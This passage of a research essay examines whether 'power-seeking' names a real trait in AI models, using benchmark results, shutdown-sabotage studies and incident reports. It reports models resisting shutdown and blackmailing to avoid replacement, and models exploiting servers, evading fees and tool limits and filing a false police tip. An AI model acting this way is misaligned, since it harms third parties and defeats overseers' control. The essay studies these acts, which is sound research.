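The two explanations predict different behavior when a model can gain access that is useless now but might help later. A model that seeks power for whatever goals may come up has a reason to take that access, while a merely persistent model does not. SysAdmin offered some opportunities of this kind, because all ten jobs took place on one machine and a model could have left itself a login key for later. Human reviewers confirmed power-seeking of any kind in only 40 of 2,800 tasks. That is some evidence against a general tendency to seek power, at least in these models and over sequences this short.

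Azarm and colleagues also found power-seeking in 8.7% of tasks on which a model took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of tasks with five turns or fewer. This suggests persistence, but the longer tasks also gave the model about four times as many chances to do something wrong. A cleaner test would measure persistence separately, for instance by how long a model keeps working on a harmless, unsolvable puzzle, and then check whether a power-seeking score predicts anything that persistence doesn't.

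Another rival explanation is that the model is complying with its prompt. When Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and ignore termination signals, the judge found power-seeking in all 40 runs. These runs were a check on the judge, but they also show that obedience alone can produce every act on the list. Unclear instructions can have a similar effect. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues reported that models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to keep solving mathematics problems. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, a later analysis traced much of this to ambiguity about whether the model should finish the problems or allow the shutdown.

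A model can appear restrained when it only lacks ability or gives up early. Grok 4 Fast had no confirmed power-seeking in 400 tasks, but it also completed the fewest tasks, because it usually gave up on hard ones after four or five turns. A fair comparison would have to include scores for general capability and for how early a model quits.

Suspicion of being tested is harder to rule out. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of it in only 11 runs, one of which included a shortcut, but a model may suspect a test without writing that it does. Suspicion could also make behavior worse, because a model that takes its surroundings for a harmless simulation may do things it would avoid if it thought the damage was real.

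Models may also be imitating stories. Anthropic had earlier found that its models sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports the company's view that this behavior originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. If so, power-seeking should be most common in dramatic situations. Imitation may well explain the blackmail, but it does not explain the results of the two benchmarks. In one, existential stakes made no difference. In the other, models sought power in 1% of tasks when threatened with termination for poor results, compared with 2% without the threat.

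Finally, the score has to predict better than scores for arbitrary traits. Models that behave well in one respect tend to behave well in others, so almost any set of faults will partly predict other faults. In Petrova and Burden's tests, two behaviors correlated 0.54 on average. If every pair correlated that strongly, a score built from five behaviors picked at random would correlate about 0.68 with a sixth. A power-seeking score that did equally well would be no better than a score for apologizing too much, miscounting words and leaving temporary files behind. Researchers could assemble 1,000 such traits from unrelated acts that happen about as often as the power-seeking ones, much as the lie-detection studies used random directions. The power-seeking score should then predict a new power-seeking act better than at least 950 of them do.

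Nobody has made this comparison, or predicted power-seeking in one benchmark from scores in another. Claude Opus 4.6 is the only model that has been tested on both SysAdmin and *Instrumental Choices*. It took no shortcuts in 168 runs of *Instrumental Choices*, but it rejected most orders to stop in SysAdmin. Results from one model can't establish how the two benchmarks are related, but they are a reason not to assume that a model that respects budgets will also accept interruption.

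### Claude on the open internet

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of action that its Claude models took on real websites and servers. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of a web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal.

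Three of these four kinds of action gave a model access that someone had meant to deny it. The fourth, the case of the form, did not. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's assignment was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Sending a false tip completes that assignment but gives the model no power over anything. Persistence at the task therefore covers all four kinds of action, while power-seeking covers at most three.

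Anthropic reached a similar diagnosis of worse incidents it had disclosed in July and September. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that the company had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. One uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic's assessment identified two recurring problems, neither of which amounts to wanting power. One was recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and the other was biased reasoning, in which Claude disregarded evidence that it was on the real internet.

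The company was judging its own products, though it had arranged for the outside evaluator METR to examine the incidents. A reckless model can also do as much damage as an ambitious one, but only the reckless one should be safer when it has an easy task or a permitted way to report failure.

Some evidence supports that expectation. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked-route condition with the two Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the models to report obstacles instead of breaking rules cut this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an official way to record that the task was blocked. The samples are small, but a reminder would probably not have had such a large effect if the models had a strong drive for power.

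The October report cannot be used for steps 2 and 3. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that it does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs that had an incident. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether a model that gets around a fee is also more likely to exploit a server.

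### Changing the parts one at a time

In step 4, researchers would compute a direction for each of three behaviors, using runs in which a model took access it didn't need, resisted a stop order or widened its own authority. They would then steer along each direction and measure all three behaviors. The nine results would form a table for the rank-one test, which checks whether steering along each direction produces the same pattern of effects.

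Researchers should also steer persistence. If reducing a model's persistence on insoluble puzzles also stopped it from taking credits and resisting shutdown, "persistent" would be a strong candidate to replace "power-seeking". If it stopped the model from taking credits but not from resisting shutdown, "power-seeking" would need to be split into separate terms for the two behaviors.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* comes closest to a start. It aimed to steer a very small open model toward accepting shutdown without changing its answers on other tasks. The model chose between the answers KEEP and STOP in made-up shutdown scenarios. Even complete success would fill in only part of the table, because researchers would still have to measure whether the same change made a model less inclined to gather resources. Answering KEEP is also very different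 from tampering with a real control.

A finding about an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that the internal causes of power-seeking may also cause behavior the word doesn't cover. Blockport's *Anthropic probed Claude AI that planned blackmail, cheated* reports that Anthropic's researchers found an internal pattern they labeled "desperation", which rose under pressure and made both blackmail and cheating more likely. Most lists of power-seeking acts include blackmail to prevent one's replacement but not cheating on a programming task. If such a pattern caused much of this behavior, it would cut across the category of power-seeking, as premise 3 of the eliminativist argument requires. Two kinds of misconduct in one unreleased model are not enough to establish that.

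### Whether other words do better

A critic who wants to abolish the term "power-seeking" has to propose a replacement and test it on the same cases. The obvious candidates are "reckless" and "readier to break rules when blocked". These are ordinary words, like "flattery" and "agreement", and no list of internal features is ready to serve as an alternative yet.

The 1,680 runs of *Instrumental Choices* give a rough idea of such a comparison. Someone who knows only that shortcuts occur in 5.1% of runs needs about 490 bits to record which runs had one. Knowing whether the model was one of the two Gemini models saves 67 bits, and knowing which of the eight conditions applied saves 61, not counting the bits needed to state the labels and rates. Describing the situation therefore saves nearly as many bits as describing the model. A trait word that describes only the model leaves out the situation,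 as "honest" did for children who were honest with some people and not with others.

The groups in this calculation were chosen after the results were in, so it can't be used to choose between the words. For that, researchers would have to write down predictions from each vocabulary before running a new set of tasks. They would also have to penalize each vocabulary for the rules needed to apply its words, since "reckless" may require as much interpretation as "power-seeking" does.

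### When results conflict

Power-seeking might pass step 3 but fail step 4, meaning that a score predicts new acts but no single internal change affects them all. We would expect this if Bostrom's argument is right, or if training had bundled unrelated habits together. People could then keep using the word for forecasting, but they would need to recheck the forecast after any retraining and could not expect that removing one habit would remove the others.

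Conversely, steering a model along some direction might make it grab resources, resist shutdown and demand authority, even though differences between models along that direction predict nothing about their ordinary behavior. The most likely explanation would be that the steering makes the model play a villain. This would show that the model can represent power-seeking, as presumably any model trained on enough novels can, but it would not justify calling the model power-seeking when nobody is steering it.

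A score might also predict behavior in familiar settings but not elsewhere. If it works across a dozen simulated offices but not on the open internet, it may depend on something the simulations share, such as signs of being a test. The finding should then be reported only as "takes forbidden shortcuts in simulated office work." Since "power-seeking" is meant to warn about unfamiliar situations, this limit nearly defeats the word's purpose.

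### What a null result needs

Showing that a trait word names nothing is different from showing that one probe failed or that the models tested do not vary, and it is much harder.

If a probe finds no power-seeking direction, the method may be at fault. Before concluding anything about the word, researchers should show that the same probe finds one in a model they have trained to seek power, and that it isn't merely detecting the training. Azarm and colleagues checked their judge in a similar way, using the 40 runs in which they had ordered the model to misbehave. Blatant cases are the easiest to catch, however, so the check is weaker evidence about subtle ones.

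If models do not vary, no correlation between acts can appear. Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in 168 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8% (roughly 3 divided by the number of runs). Those runs were three repetitions of 56 situations, so if repeating a situation adds no information, the limit rises to about 5%. A perfect record of this size is evidence against common misbehavior, but it can't show whether rare misbehavior occurs.

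Low rates also make correlations between acts harder to detect. Suppose models commit some act in 1% of runs on average, and their true rates differ by a standard deviation of half a percentage point. With 400 runs per model, chance adds about as much variation as the true differences do. If two such acts had the same true rate in each model, their measured rates would correlate at only about 0.5. Raising that correlation to 0.9 would take about 3,600 runs per model for each act. If the act happened in 20% of runs, with a standard deviation of ten points, about 150 runs would be enough. Testers therefore learn more from situations that provoke the act, such as a blocked official route, than from millions of uneventful transcripts.

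Researchers would also need many more than seven models. With seven, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.75 to 0.75. To rule out even the weak correlation of 0.2 found among Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren, they would need nearly 100 reasonably independent models. Ten versions of Gemini would not count as ten, because they are too closely related. There may not be 100 such models, so researchers might have to train small ones in different ways.

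Someone could say that the word names nothing only after all these tests. The models would have to differ reliably in each act, and the acts would have to be unrelated across many models and settings. The score would have to do no better than scores for arbitrary traits, and changing the parts would have to affect each act separately. Even then, researchers might split the word rather than drop it, because "resists shutdown" could name something stable by itself. To drop the word altogether, they would have to find that the separate acts aren't consistent across settings either, so that a model's resistance to shutdown in one setting doesn't predict its resistance in the next. The ambiguity in the 2025 shutdown experiment suggests how that could happen, since much of what looked like a disposition to resist depended on how the instructions were worded.

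This test has not yet settled whether "power-seeking" picks out anything. The seven SysAdmin models varied too little, and the Gemini models may differ from the rest only in rule-breaking. Until someone runs the missing steps, it is more accurate to report the particular acts and the conditions in which they occurred.

### Keeping the word as a rule

"Power-seeking" could fail all of these tests as a description of models and still be a good name for something they must not do. Landowners need the word "trespassing", for example, though no psychologist would look for a trespassing trait behind both burglars and lost hikers. System administrators have a similar rule, the principle of least privilege, which gives each user only the access the job requires. Azarm and colleagues built their benchmark on it. A model breaks the rule when it takes more access than its job requires, whether from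 ambition, stubbornness or a misread instruction.

A rule of this kind needs a clear list of acts and a judge who applies it consistently, so step 1 matters as much for a rule as for a trait. The acts don't have to share a cause or predict one another. The university whose server ran Claude's commands has grounds for complaint whether or not they do. A company that records a violation knows what its model did, but it needs the evidence from steps 2 and 3 to infer what else the model is likely to do.
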